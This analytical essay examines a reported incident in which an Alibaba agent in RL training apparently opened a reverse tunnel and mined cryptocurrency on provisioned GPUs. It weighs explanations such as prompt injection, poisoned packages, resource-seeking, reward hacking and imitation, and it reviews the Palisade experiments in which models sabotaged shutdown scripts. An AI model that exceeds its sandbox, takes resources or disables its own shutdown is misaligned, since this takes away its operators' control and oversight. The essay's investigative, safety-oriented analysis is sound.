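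The model's logs are better evidence because they contain the text of the agent's commands. The table shows what the logs would probably contain under different explanations.

| Explanation | Do alerts match episodes? | What the agent's log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder acting independently | Only by chance | No related command |
| An infected sandbox image | Yes | No related command, and traffic may start before the agent acts |
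| A malicious software package | Yes | An ordinary command to install or run something |
| Instructions planted in a file or web page | Yes | A mining or tunnel command, with the planted text earlier in the log |
| The agent's own initiative | Yes | A mining or tunnel command, with nothing earlier that asks for it |

The team's description fits the last two rows best. The researchers state that the agent established the tunnel, and "proactively" would be an odd word for an agent that had only installed a library. An engineer reading a log is also unlikely to confuse an installation command with one that contains a mining pool's address. But "code-execution steps that led to these network actions" could describe an installation too. The safety tests the team built later included malicious files and vulnerable software packages, so the team knew about this danger, but it does not mention checking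 for them in the original episodes.

It seems more likely than not that the agent itself wrote at least the tunnel command, but that judgment relies on the team's reading of logs that nobody outside the team has seen. Publishing a few lines from one log, with the addresses blacked out, would have made the case much stronger.

### What the team left out

The passage omits many details that a security incident report would normally include, several of which would help establish what happened.

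- The number of episodes involved, and the total from which they came. The researchers presumably have these figures, because they ran a statistical analysis. Ten cases in a million episodes would be a curiosity, but ten in a thousand would point to a habit.
- How long the mining lasted, and how many days passed between the first alert and the diagnosis.
- The currency, the earnings and the wallet, meaning the account that was to receive the coins. The wallet would be especially informative. If it belonged to a known criminal group, malicious code or a planted instruction would be the likely cause. If it was a sample address from a manual, the agent had probably copied an example, and it would have earned nothing for itself.
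- The address at the other end of the tunnel, and what passed through it.
- The model that was acting, and its checkpoint (the saved version of its parameters at that stage of training). The passage refers only to "the agent", and later critics have questioned whether this was ROME at all.
- The text of the tasks. Without it, outsiders cannot check the statement that the tasks did not call for any of these actions, or see whether they involved network administration or security.
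- How code in a sandbox got the use of a GPU. The team's phrase "provisioned GPU capacity" fits both a GPU that the sandbox already had and one on another machine that the agent broke into.

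## Doubts about which model did it, on what task and why

Within days of Long's post on X, readers had begun guessing at the missing details. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, under *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*. The LessWrong post claimed that the model had concluded that money would help it finish its task, and that Alibaba employees had first noticed odd figures for resource use. The team reported no such conclusion, and its first warning came from a firewall. One commenter downvoted the post, objecting that nobody had confirmed the incident and that the team had neither defined "instrumental" nor justified the causal claim behind it. The poster replied that any researcher in this field would know what the word meant. It is hard to say anything useful about motives without knowing which model acted and what its task was.

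### ROME or one of its teachers

The evidence for a teacher model includes the passage's position in the technical report, in the part on data and before the part on training. The passage opens with the words "rolling out the instances for the trajectory", which is how the team describes producing examples. An instance is a packaged task, and a few pages earlier the team describes the Trajectory Agent, which ran several agent frameworks with different language models on such tasks and recorded the results. After the incident, the team gathered logs "across the entire dataset" and prepared safety examples for "subsequent post-training", by which it meant both fine-tuning and RL. A reader in the LessWrong discussion inferred that the incident came before ROME's RL and that Claude or the large Qwen model was therefore responsible. The same reader worried that if the team had been unclear about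 this, it might have mixed up other things too.

Other phrases fit a model in training much better. The team writes that its first signal did not come from "training curves", and a model that only produces examples has no training curve. The team matched the alerts against "RL traces". It also attributes the behaviour to RL twice, with the phrases "during iterative RL optimization" and "under RL optimization".

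The term "RL traces" is the easiest of these to explain away. Data production, training and evaluation all used the same sandboxes and agent framework, so engineers may have used one name for all the logs. The two statements about optimization are harder to explain away, because they would be false if a teacher model had acted.

Both sets of phrases make sense if the team trained ROME more than once. An early version may have misbehaved during RL, after which the team wrote safety examples and used them in the next version's fine-tuning and RL. The passage would then belong in the part on data because it explains why the safety examples exist, and "subsequent" would mean the next round of training. The word "iterative" hints at this, and developers often work this way, but the team does not describe an earlier version, so this is a conjecture. It still seems more likely than the teacher-model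 explanation, because it does not require the team to have been wrong about its own experiment.

If a teacher model was responsible, the behaviour came from a finished model that other people were also using. ROME's reward and credit formula would have had nothing to do with the incident, and the team's warning about RL would be based on a mistake. Claude and Qwen3-Coder-480B had many users in late 2025, and in that case one might expect some of them to have found miners on their own servers. This is only weak evidence against a teacher being responsible, because few users run a model on tens of thousands of tasks behind a firewall that monitors for mining.

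### The security-audit explanation

Someone soon replied to the reader who had proposed a teacher model, pointing to a post on X that another participant had called a "followup from Alibaba". The post came from an account named FutureLab2025. According to the text quoted on LessWrong, a model had been "tasked with a security audit" to investigate abnormal CPU usage on a server, but it "went off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". The poster added that nobody had asked for this, that safety monitoring had caught it at once, and that it had happened in a strictly isolated sandbox.

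This post went up at about 03:50 UTC on 8 March 2026, according to the time encoded in the number X assigned to it. That was shortly before noon on a Sunday in Beijing, the day after Axios published its story on the incident.

The account's name suggests a connection with the team. On the public page for the training software, Alibaba's *ROLL*, the developers call themselves the Taotian Future Living Lab and the Alibaba AI Engine Team, and they advertise an X account. (Taotian is Alibaba's Chinese retail business, which runs Taobao and Tmall.) He and colleagues link to ROME under the account name FutureLivingLab on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. FutureLab2025 would be a natural name for the lab's X account, but anyone could have registered it, and only the similar name ties it to the lab. Even if the account is genuine, whoever writes the lab's posts may not have read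 the logs.

The post is also hard to reconcile with what the team had published.

| Point | The team's technical report | The FutureLab2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm, and the team at first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder | "Our safety monitoring" caught it immediately |
| Frequency | Violations recurred across multiple runs | One incident |
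| Sandbox | The agent acted outside the intended limits | Everything stayed inside, with no outside effect |
| Mining | The agent used GPU capacity to mine | The model simulated a miner during a task about CPU use |
| Tunnel | The agent opened and used one to an external address | No mention |
| Follow-up | The team had already built safety examples | The developers will use the incident as a negative example in future RL |

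The audit fits the statement that the mining was "not requested by the task prompts", because asking an agent to find out why a processor is busy is not asking it to start a miner. But if this was the task, the team left out the most useful fact about the mining. It is much less surprising for an agent to start a miner while investigating a suspicious process than while repairing a date function.

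Whether the audit explains the alerts depends on what "simulate" means. The simplest simulation is a short script, named after a mining program, that keeps the processor busy with pointless arithmetic. It sends nothing over the network, so the firewall would have had nothing to flag. A more realistic one might also contact the address of a real mining pool, which would trigger an alert even though no mining took place. Or the model might have downloaded and run a real mining program, perhaps with an invented wallet.

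The team said that mining took GPU capacity away from training. That would be true only if the real mining program ran on a machine where it could use a GPU. The post describes a task involving ordinary processors. A model staging abnormal CPU use would have had no reason to look for a GPU, although some mining programs can use one if it is available.

The tunnel is harder to explain this way. Even an agent staging a whole break-in, with a miner and a back door, would not need a working connection to an outside machine. The post's author mentions only the miner.

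A model might fake the thing it was supposed to investigate because there was nothing to find. A fresh sandbox runs very few programs, so an agent told to explain abnormal CPU use might see a nearly idle processor, conclude that the exercise was incomplete and start a miner to complete it. One LessWrong reader took the post to mean that a teacher had been staging an attack for a student model to investigate. The post's author did not write that, but the technical report makes the idea more plausible than it sounds. The team used another component, the Instance Builder Agent, to turn rough task ideas into working exercises, each with its own software environment. Some of the ideas came from discussions of system administration on developer forums. An agent building an exercise about a hidden miner would have to put something in the sandbox for the next agent to find. If that is what happened,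 the model was doing its job too literally, and the team's statement that the task did not call for mining would be misleading.

The post may describe one of several episodes, or an unrelated incident that its author confused with the famous one. It may also be an attempt to calm people. If it is accurate about even one episode, the mining in that episode was part of a staged scenario, and citing it as a case of an AI seeking money would be wrong. But the post is too poorly sourced, and differs from the report on too many points, to replace the team's account. Even if accurate, it doesn't explain the tunnel or the GPUs.

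### Intruders, employees and poisoned packages

Other readers doubted that a model was responsible at all. Criminals have often mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba Cloud, which Trend Micro attributed partly to the default settings of the company's rented servers. Users have full administrator rights by default, so an attacker who gets in through a weak password or a software flaw has them too. Trend Micro showed attackers using these rights to install Diamorphine, a rootkit (a program that hides other programs from the server's owner). Alibaba's preinstalled security software sends a warning when it detects a mining script, but the customer has to stop the script.

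An intruder could therefore have escaped the team's own monitoring. But if the team matched the alerts to the agent's episodes and read the model's logs correctly, an intruder acting independently of the agent is almost ruled out.

The better alternative explanation is that the agent itself installed malicious software. In the LessWrong thread begun by sfv, a commenter asked why the team was sure that the agent had not installed a malicious package through pip, the standard tool for adding software libraries to Python. The commenter mainly argued that the tunnel would be nearly useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outsider who wanted to search manually for something to exploit.

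Another participant in the thread thought the agent had treated the sandbox as an obstacle and tried to get through it to obtain more resources for its task. This does not quite answer the argument, because an agent that can open an SSH connection to an outside machine already has a way out, and a reverse tunnel adds a way in. A stronger reply is that agents in training do many useless things. Asking who benefits works well for human suspects, who seldom go to trouble for nothing, but a language model may write a tunnel command because similar commands appeared in similar situations in its training data. Still, an attacker is more likely than an agent to open such a tunnel, so the commenter is right to count it as evidence for an attacker.

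A poisoned package would also explain the odd timing of the alerts. ROME's RL reused about 2,000 tasks. Suppose each training step draws 50 of them at random and one task needs the poisoned package. That task comes up once every 40 steps on average, but sometimes twice in quick succession and sometimes not for 100 steps. The violations would then have "recurred intermittently with no clear temporal pattern", as the team reported. An agent that occasionally misbehaved without such a package would produce the same pattern, but its bad episodes would be spread over many tasks instead of all coming from one. The team must have known which task each bad episode came from, so it could have checked this in a few minutes.

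The team's quality checks would probably not have caught such a package. They tested whether a project compiled, whether its tests passed and whether the tests matched the instructions, and a project can pass all three checks and still start a miner in the background. But much of the material came from popular, actively maintained GitHub projects, where someone is more likely to notice a malicious dependency than in obscure projects.

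Prompt injection through planted text fits the description of the logs better than an ordinary poisoned package does, because it would leave the mining or tunnel command in the agent's own log, as the team's account seems to require. It would also concentrate the bad episodes in a few tasks, and the planted text would still be there for the team to find. But the attacker must have written the text with AI agents in mind, whereas a poisoned package works on anyone who installs it. Prompt injection therefore seems less likely to have happened by chance in training material collected from public code.

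Fewer people suspect an employee, but an employee with access to the cluster could easily have used a GPU, whereas it is unclear how code in a sandbox got hold of one. A reverse tunnel is also a common way to reach a work machine from home. The logs count against this explanation, because an employee's own mining job would not coincide with the agent's episodes. The employee would have had to hide the miner in the task environments or get the agent to start it. This could have shifted the blame to the agent, but it would be a strange choice for someone who could have run the job directly.

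*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* describes it as unimaginable that competent researchers would read the logs and miss an employee's code or an injected prompt. Another participant replied, "I absolutely can imagine that." The researchers were specialists in training models, and nothing in their account indicates that a security team examined the servers. Such mistakes are common in security work, where the program that makes a connection is often not the one that caused it. But the argument is stronger for grosser errors, because a planted instruction to mine cryptocurrency would be fairly conspicuous to anyone who read the whole trajectory and not just the command that matched the alert.

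Two arguments count against the team having invented the story. The LessWrong poster argued that liars would have elaborated on the incident to promote the report, whereas this team gave it two paragraphs and then said nothing while the passage went unread for weeks. Separately, participants in the thread begun by sfv looked up Chinese law and found that China has heavily restricted cryptocurrency business since a crackdown in 2021, and that a company caught mining at scale can lose its permits and its power supply. If their reading, which relied partly on AI summaries of Chinese legal articles, is roughly right, a Chinese company had little to gain by making up a story about miners on its own servers. The researchers could still have exaggerated, honestly believing that their agent had done something remarkable and describing it more dramatically than the logs justified.

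### Whether an AI wrote the passage

Someone at Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran the technical report through its detector. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion, the detector classified most parts as human-written but the story of the rogue agent as AI-written.

Another participant dismissed such detectors as unreliable and posted a paragraph they had written by hand, containing the stock phrase "as an AI language model", that Pangram had wrongly flagged. A third replied that a short text containing that phrase was a poor test, and that Pangram gave fewer false alarms than almost all its competitors. The third participant also said that LessWrong itself uses Pangram to screen posts, and had thought the passage sounded machine-written before hearing of the result.

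The two paragraphs on the incident run to about 350 words, which gives a detector more text to judge than a single sentence would. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred human-written passages of that length, it has a one in three chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a report with 40 of them. But its chance of wrongly flagging this particular passage, which people had picked out for other reasons, is still only one in a hundred. So the result is probably correct if Pangram is anywhere near as accurate as its defenders believe.

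Even a correct result would be weak evidence that the incident never happened. Researchers who don't write in English every day often have a language model turn their notes into prose, and they can do this whether the story is true or false. Only this part may have stood out because a different member of a large team wrote it, or because someone added it late and in a hurry.

The possibility that a language model chose some of the wording mainly weakens arguments that depend on single words. The team wrote that the agent was "proactively initiating" commands, that it "used" the tunnel as well as opening it, and that the actions were "instrumental side effects". Readers have examined these words closely because the team published so little else. One participant on LessWrong asked Claude what "instrumental" meant here and got a long answer about its two senses. If a language model chose the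 word to make a sentence flow, the team may not have intended either sense. The team presumably read the passage before signing it and would have noticed a tunnel that did not exist, but they may well have missed an adverb that made the agent sound more deliberate than it was.

The same applies to the dispute over ROME and its teachers. A model told only that the incident happened "during RL" could easily have produced both phrases about optimization. If so, they are a single piece of evidence.

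### What the betting showed

Readers also set up questions about the incident on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with play money. The price of a YES share is meant to reflect traders' estimate of the probability of YES, but it depends heavily on the rules for settling the question, which differed between these questions.

In the first market, YES wins if no significant evidence that something other than the AI was responsible has appeared by the closing date, or if a trusted third party validates the story. The market's creator promised to use judgment in ambiguous cases and not to bet. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that under these rules YES wins if nothing more comes out before 2028. Another reader therefore opened a second market, in which YES wins only if significant evidence for the story emerges.

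Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the AI did it on its own initiative, and a 20 percent chance that, if it did not, contrary evidence will become public in time. In the first market, YES loses only if the story is false and someone shows it to be false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent. The trader should therefore pay up to 88 cents on the dollar for YES. If the trader also sees a 10 percent chance that good supporting evidence will appear if the story is true, YES in the second market is worth at most 4 cents, and neither price is close to the trader's 40 percent belief.

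One participant described Manifold's traders in March as "a little skeptical". The explanations available for a NO were an outside hacker using prompt injection, an employee using the model to mine, and dishonest authors. Participants noticed that there was no general category for other causes, which would have covered a poisoned package, and no option for an AI that had acted unprompted but without any instrumental reason. The security audit would not have fitted neatly under any of the options. The prices are therefore a poor guide to what happened, and even to informed opinion about it.

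New evidence would have to come mainly from Alibaba, and by December 2026 neither the company nor the team appears to have published the logs or a fuller explanation. Alibaba's news list for ROLL, which runs to 16 June 2026, covers the ROME report, new features and a later paper, but not the incident. The developers' website, ROLL Team's *Elite RL Research Team*, has publications up to March 2026, the month of the press coverage, and describes ROME without mentioning mining or the tunnel.

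## Resource-seeking, reward hacking and other explanations compared

If the agent wrote the mining and tunnel commands itself, something in its training or task must have made them likely. Much of the public discussion has assumed that the agent was seeking resources, an idea from a theory that predates today's language models. The other obvious explanation, reward hacking, does not explain the mining well. Three more ordinary explanations deserve at least as much attention.

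### Resources as a means to almost any goal

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own racehorses both have a use for money.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More time, space, energy and matter would help it pursue that goal, and the goal gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from. The robot would therefore try to break into other machines and steal resources, even though nobody had given it a harmful goal.

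The resource-seeking argument applies to agents that pick whatever actions are most likely to achieve their goals. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would come to fit this description because irrational ones waste resources or let others exploit them. The resources must also help with the goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states the drive as a conditional, in which you should try to get more resources if having more helps you play better chess. An agent repairing a date function would meet that condition only if cryptocurrency helped it make the repair, which seems unlikely.

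The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would help them achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have good reason to file tax returns whatever their other goals, but nobody would call this a drive.

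Bostrom also described when an agent is less likely to seek resources. An agent has to recognise that resources would help it, and more intelligent agents are more likely to do so, which is why the paper concentrates on superintelligent ones. An agent may also find resources not worth pursuing if they are hard to acquire or if it cannot turn them into anything useful. But even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring them. For example, an agent told to make 32 paperclips might do so to check its work again and again, as long as this had no downside and it had no better option.

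A coding agent could use extra computing power in the same way, to run more tests. But mining uses up computing power to produce coins, so it would help only if the coins bought something worth more than the GPU time used to mine them. If a GPU earned a dollar a day by mining and an attempt at the task lasted an hour, the agent would earn about four cents, which a mining pool would probably hold back until the balance reached a minimum. The agent would then have to find a seller, pay and receive the goods before the attempt ended. An agent with a poor grasp of economics might try this anyway, but the theory is about agents that choose means well, so it gives no reason to expect such a mistake.

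The other acts fit somewhat better. Probing a network takes only a few commands and can turn up files, software or machines that are useful for many tasks. An outside connection could be useful too, although a reverse tunnel is an odd choice.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The informal argument leaves open how many goals count as "a wide range". Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered this mathematically for a simplified environment, the Markov decision process. This process has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities that each action leads to other states. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

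Their measure of power is an average over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. States that give the agent more options have more power. For example, if every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

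An agent is at a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other leads to two rooms, either of which it can stay in forever. The rewards 1, 2 and 5 can be assigned to these three end points in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them and a room gets it in the other four, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in four cases out of six. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that whenever an assignment of rewards favours the smaller set of options, swapping some of the rewards gives an assignment that favours the larger set, so the smaller set can't be favoured in more than half the cases.

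The theorems require environments with this kind of symmetry, a finite number of states and an agent that acts optimally. They cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The claim that would bear on mining, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, is only a conjecture in the paper. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to many decision procedures that can be retargeted, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, redirects them to different outcomes.

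The theorems do little to explain ROME's behaviour. They show that most reward functions favour keeping options open, where "most" means most of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, each counted equally. Alibaba's team deliberately rewarded passing the unit tests, and its discount slightly favoured shorter runs, so an agent trained this way has reason to finish promptly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

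### From useful to pursued

Even an agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to one. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

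In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney had already replied to earlier criticism of this kind, including Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* and a 2024 paper by Thorstad. Gallow asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow did not think power-seeking was among the convergent goals.

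Tarsney conceded that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and set out to supply part of one. The proof represents an agent's choices as a decision tree and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). It treats the agent's goals as random, so that it favours no outcome in advance. Tarsney argues that under these assumptions power is a convergent goal in several precise senses. But this result often doesn't predict what an agent will do, because one cannot rank many pairs of options by power without knowing what the agent wants. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

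This seems to me a better defence of the first of Thorstad's two claims than of the second. Randomly chosen goals will rarely include respect for property, but developers do not choose goals at random, and a model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about property. But Thorstad relies rather heavily on what models say in conversation. GPT-4o, asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours for use in experiments. A model can answer that question correctly and still act differently after training that scores only unit tests.

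The agent in the incident had no prospect of near-absolute power, and Tarsney's ranking does not order the kind of options it had. Searching for the leap-year rule makes a repair more likely, and starting a miner might yield a few cents. Which of these gives an agent more power depends on what it is trying to do. Instrumental convergence therefore makes a resource motive conceivable here without making it likely.

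### Why mining is a poor fit for reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend, without doing what the score was meant to measure. Repairing a bug by an unexpected but sound method is therefore not reward hacking, and neither is misbehavior that leaves the score unchanged.

Thorstad repeats two well-known examples. An agent rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, was rewarded for the height of the red brick and learned to stand it on its end instead. Omohundro described the same danger in a chess robot whose goal is to maximise its internal count of games won, since it could increase the count directly. In the date task, the agent could write a broken function that still passes the tests by recognising the dates most likely to appear in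 them and returning stored answers.

*Let It Flow* warns that faulty tests can teach an agent to "exploit evaluator weaknesses rather than solve the task". To guard against this, the team used a separate Review Agent to look for cases where a solution could pass all the tests and still miss the real objective. During RL, the team also kept the test files out of the sandbox until the agent had finished, so that the agent could not read them or tailor its work to them. The team was clearly familiar with reward hacking, but it did not describe the mining in those terms.

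A miner does not make a unit test pass. The reward ignored mining, which is different from paying for it.

Reward hacking could explain some of the other behaviour. Since the tests were somewhere outside the sandbox, an agent trying to find them would have had to search the network, and its attempts might have looked like the probing that the firewall reported. Mining could also be a reward hack in an unusual task, such as one that scored an agent on reporting a suspicious process, because the agent could start the process and then report it. The team does not describe anything like this, but whether reward hacking could explain the mining depends on what the tasks said.

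### Luck, habit and misplaced zeal

RL can also reinforce an action that contributes nothing, like running the unrelated program in the earlier ten-step example, if it happens to occur in a few attempts that pass the tests. This can happen even if the agent has no plan and the tests have no flaw.

Luck cannot easily explain the first occurrence, however. A command that starts a miner has to name a program, a pool and usually a wallet. If the command were twenty tokens long and the model gave each token a one in ten chance, it would write the whole command about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The model must therefore have given these tokens fairly high probabilities at that point, either because it had learned similar commands in training or because one was already in its context.

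Imitation of training data can supply this missing first step. ROME's training material included public code and system administration exercises, and such text contains many instructions for opening reverse tunnels. It also contains instructions for installing miners, written by people who want to mine and by people explaining how to find and remove miners. A model that has learned to continue such text may repeat a pattern where it doesn't belong. For instance, after several commands that set up a server, it may add the tunnel that an administrator would have added. I find this a more natural explanation of the tunnel than of the mining, because tunnels are common in legitimate work.

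All the explanations assume that the model had learned these commands somewhere. According to the imitation explanation, the surrounding text was enough to trigger them, and the agent had no further purpose.

The remaining possibility is that the agent took a security task too far. The FutureLab2025 post described a model that simulated a miner while investigating abnormal processor use. Such an agent would be trying to complete its task, not to obtain cryptocurrency. The technical report shows that the team did work with security tasks. Its own agent benchmark, Terminal Bench Pro, has 400 tasks split evenly among eight fields, so 50 concern security and 50 system administration. Those tasks were for evaluation, so they are unlikely to be the ones involved, but the training tasks may well have included similar exercises.

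### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in their predictions about the agent's written reasoning, the mining wallet and the number of episodes over time. The table gives each prediction, followed by what is publicly known.

| Explanation | Agent's reasoning | Use of any proceeds | Frequency during training | Dependence on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking resources as a means | Links money or computing power to the task. **Known:** nothing | A wallet the agent can use, and attempts to spend. **Known:** nothing | Rises only if the resources help it pass. **Known:** no counts | More common where resources are short. **Known:** the team says the tasks did not require it |
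| Reward hacking | Discusses the tests or the score. **Known:** nothing | Irrelevant to the score. **Known:** nothing | Rises, and mostly in passing runs. **Known:** no counts | Only where mining affects a test. **Known:** no such task |
| Accidental reinforcement | Gives no reason, or an unrelated one. **Known:** nothing | Ignored. **Known:** nothing | Rises after lucky passes, then tends to fade. **Known:** irregular recurrence, no counts | Clusters around tasks with lucky passes. **Known:** "specific episodes", tasks unnamed |
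| Imitation of training data | Treats the command as routine set-up. **Known:** nothing | Wallet copied from an example, or none. **Known:** nothing | Present before RL starts. **Known:** no figures from before RL | More common in server and security work. **Known:** such material existed, tasks unnamed |
| Overdone security task | Mentions building or testing a scenario. **Known:** the FutureLab2025 post says so of one case | None expected. **Known:** nothing | Follows how often such tasks come up. **Known:** no counts | Confined to security tasks. **Known:** the same post mentions an audit |

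The proceeds column is empty, although a wallet address would be among the easiest facts to publish. The only entries about reasoning come from a post whose link to the team is uncertain. An agent's stated reasons would be much better than no evidence, but they would not settle which explanation is correct, since a model can write a plausible reason for a command it would have produced anyway.

Comparing how often mining occurred before and after RL would give stronger evidence. Suppose the team had run the fine-tuned model on 10,000 attempts before RL and found mining in three of them. If the same tasks produced three cases again after 200 updates, RL would have made no visible difference, and imitation would be the better explanation. If they produced thirty, RL had probably reinforced the behaviour, and the team could then check whether attempts with mining passed more often than the others.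 A higher pass rate would suggest that mining had some unnoticed benefit, while an equal rate would suggest that it was reinforced by accident. The team could probably have made at least part of this comparison from its logs.

The explanations can also be combined. A model might copy a tunnel command from its training data, pass the tests by luck and become slightly more likely to open a tunnel again. The probing, the tunnel and the mining may also have had different causes. My best guess for the tunnel is imitation. For the mining, I think a security task taken too far is slightly more likely than imitation, mainly because such a task would give the agent some reason to think of miners, but the evidence is too thin for much confidence. Resource-seeking remains possible for all three acts. Reward hacking is the least likely explanation of the mining unless the task was very strange.

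### "Instrumental side effects"

The team explains the events in half a sentence of *Let It Flow*, writing that they "emerged as *instrumental side effects* of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The phrase has two quite different readings.

"Instrumental" can refer to instruments, here the agent's tools. On this reading, the mining and the tunnel were by-products of letting an agent run commands freely. This use of the word is slightly unusual, but it fits the rest of the phrase, because the team calls the events side effects *of tool use*, not steps towards a goal.

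The word can also mean "serving as a means", as in "instrumental convergence". An AI safety researcher would probably know this sense, and the team italicized the phrase, as people often do with technical terms. In the same section, the team describes a test in which someone steers an agent into changing protected system files as an "expedient" way to complete its task, so the team was familiar with the idea of a harmful action as a means. But it devised that test after the incident, and it does not say that the original agent behaved this way.

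The second reading fits poorly with the noun "side effect", because the same thing can hardly be both a means and a side effect from one point of view. The phrase may be a compressed way of saying that the mining was a means for the agent and an unwanted side effect for the team. The team's statement that the actions were not required for the tasks does not rule this out, because people often use means they do not strictly need. Still, the passage cites no work on instrumental convergence and names no end that the mining was supposed to serve. I think the by-product reading is more likely, because it requires fewer assumptions about the text.

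The team gave no motive for the mining and mentioned no attempt by the agent to buy anything. The popular version of the story, in which the agent worked out that money or computing power would help with its task and tried to get some, goes beyond what the team wrote. The team also reported that the mining used up GPU capacity, which counts against the idea that the agent was trying to gain computing power.

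Readers who knew the theory seem to have supplied the motive. Semafor followed its account of the incident with a warning that powerful AIs will have "convergent instrumental goals" and a remark from Axios that crypto offers "a pathway into the economy". Both are general statements about AI and cryptocurrency, but next to a report of unauthorised mining, readers could easily take them as an explanation of this agent's behaviour. To support that explanation, the team would need to produce at least one log in which the agent connects the mining with its task.

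## What controlled experiments show about agents that overstep

In a controlled experiment, researchers can choose the model and the task, keep every log and count how often the agent oversteps. They can also investigate a puzzling result by changing one sentence of the instructions and running the task again. The Alibaba team had logs to examine when the firewall alerts came in, but it had not set up the situation as a test, and it published no counts and described no reruns with different instructions. Experiments on other models are therefore a useful check on interpretations of its account. However, none of the experiments described here used ROME, and most tested finished models, whereas the team blamed a process that happens during training.

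### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published experiments on whether models let people switch them off. Each model worked through a set of simple problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. It could change or disable that script. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper that questions how much these experiments prove, a model counted as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

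In Palisade's initial experiments, described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Sampling error puts the true rate between about 70 and 86 percent. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs. All three were OpenAI reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

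Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubted that a model that disables its own off switch does so because it wants to survive, and reran the shutdown test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team concluded from the model's written reasoning that it was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. The prompt asked it to solve a set of problems, and the shutdown would have stopped it. When the team rewrote the prompt to make clear that complying with shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance vanished.

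Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the rewritten prompt made finishing the problems a lower priority, as would be expected if it had resisted only in order to finish them. A model that valued its own survival would have had a reason to resist whichever instruction took priority.

Palisade tried even stricter wording, including a line that allowing shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this mostly lowered resistance but did not end it. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, went from resisting in 93 percent of runs to 97 percent. If an unclear prompt had been the only cause, Grok's rate should have fallen sharply. Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but thought that these could not fully explain the resistance.

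Palisade's fuller paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Results varied greatly between models and changed with small changes to the prompt. The models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the *system prompt*, a block of text that comes before anything the user writes, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, since developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt and one would expect a model to give them more weight. It is hard to see why a wish to survive would depend on where the instruction was placed. A model that sometimes gives the wrong weight to different pieces of text could easily behave this way.

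*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also separates three claims that are often conflated. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, which the experiments support. The second is that some future systems will do the same unless someone intervenes, and the third is that they will do so even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The third claim needs much more evidence than a model disabling a script to finish math problems. Similarly, even if ROME chose to mine cryptocurrency in a few episodes, that would be a weak basis for predicting what agents will do when the stakes are high.

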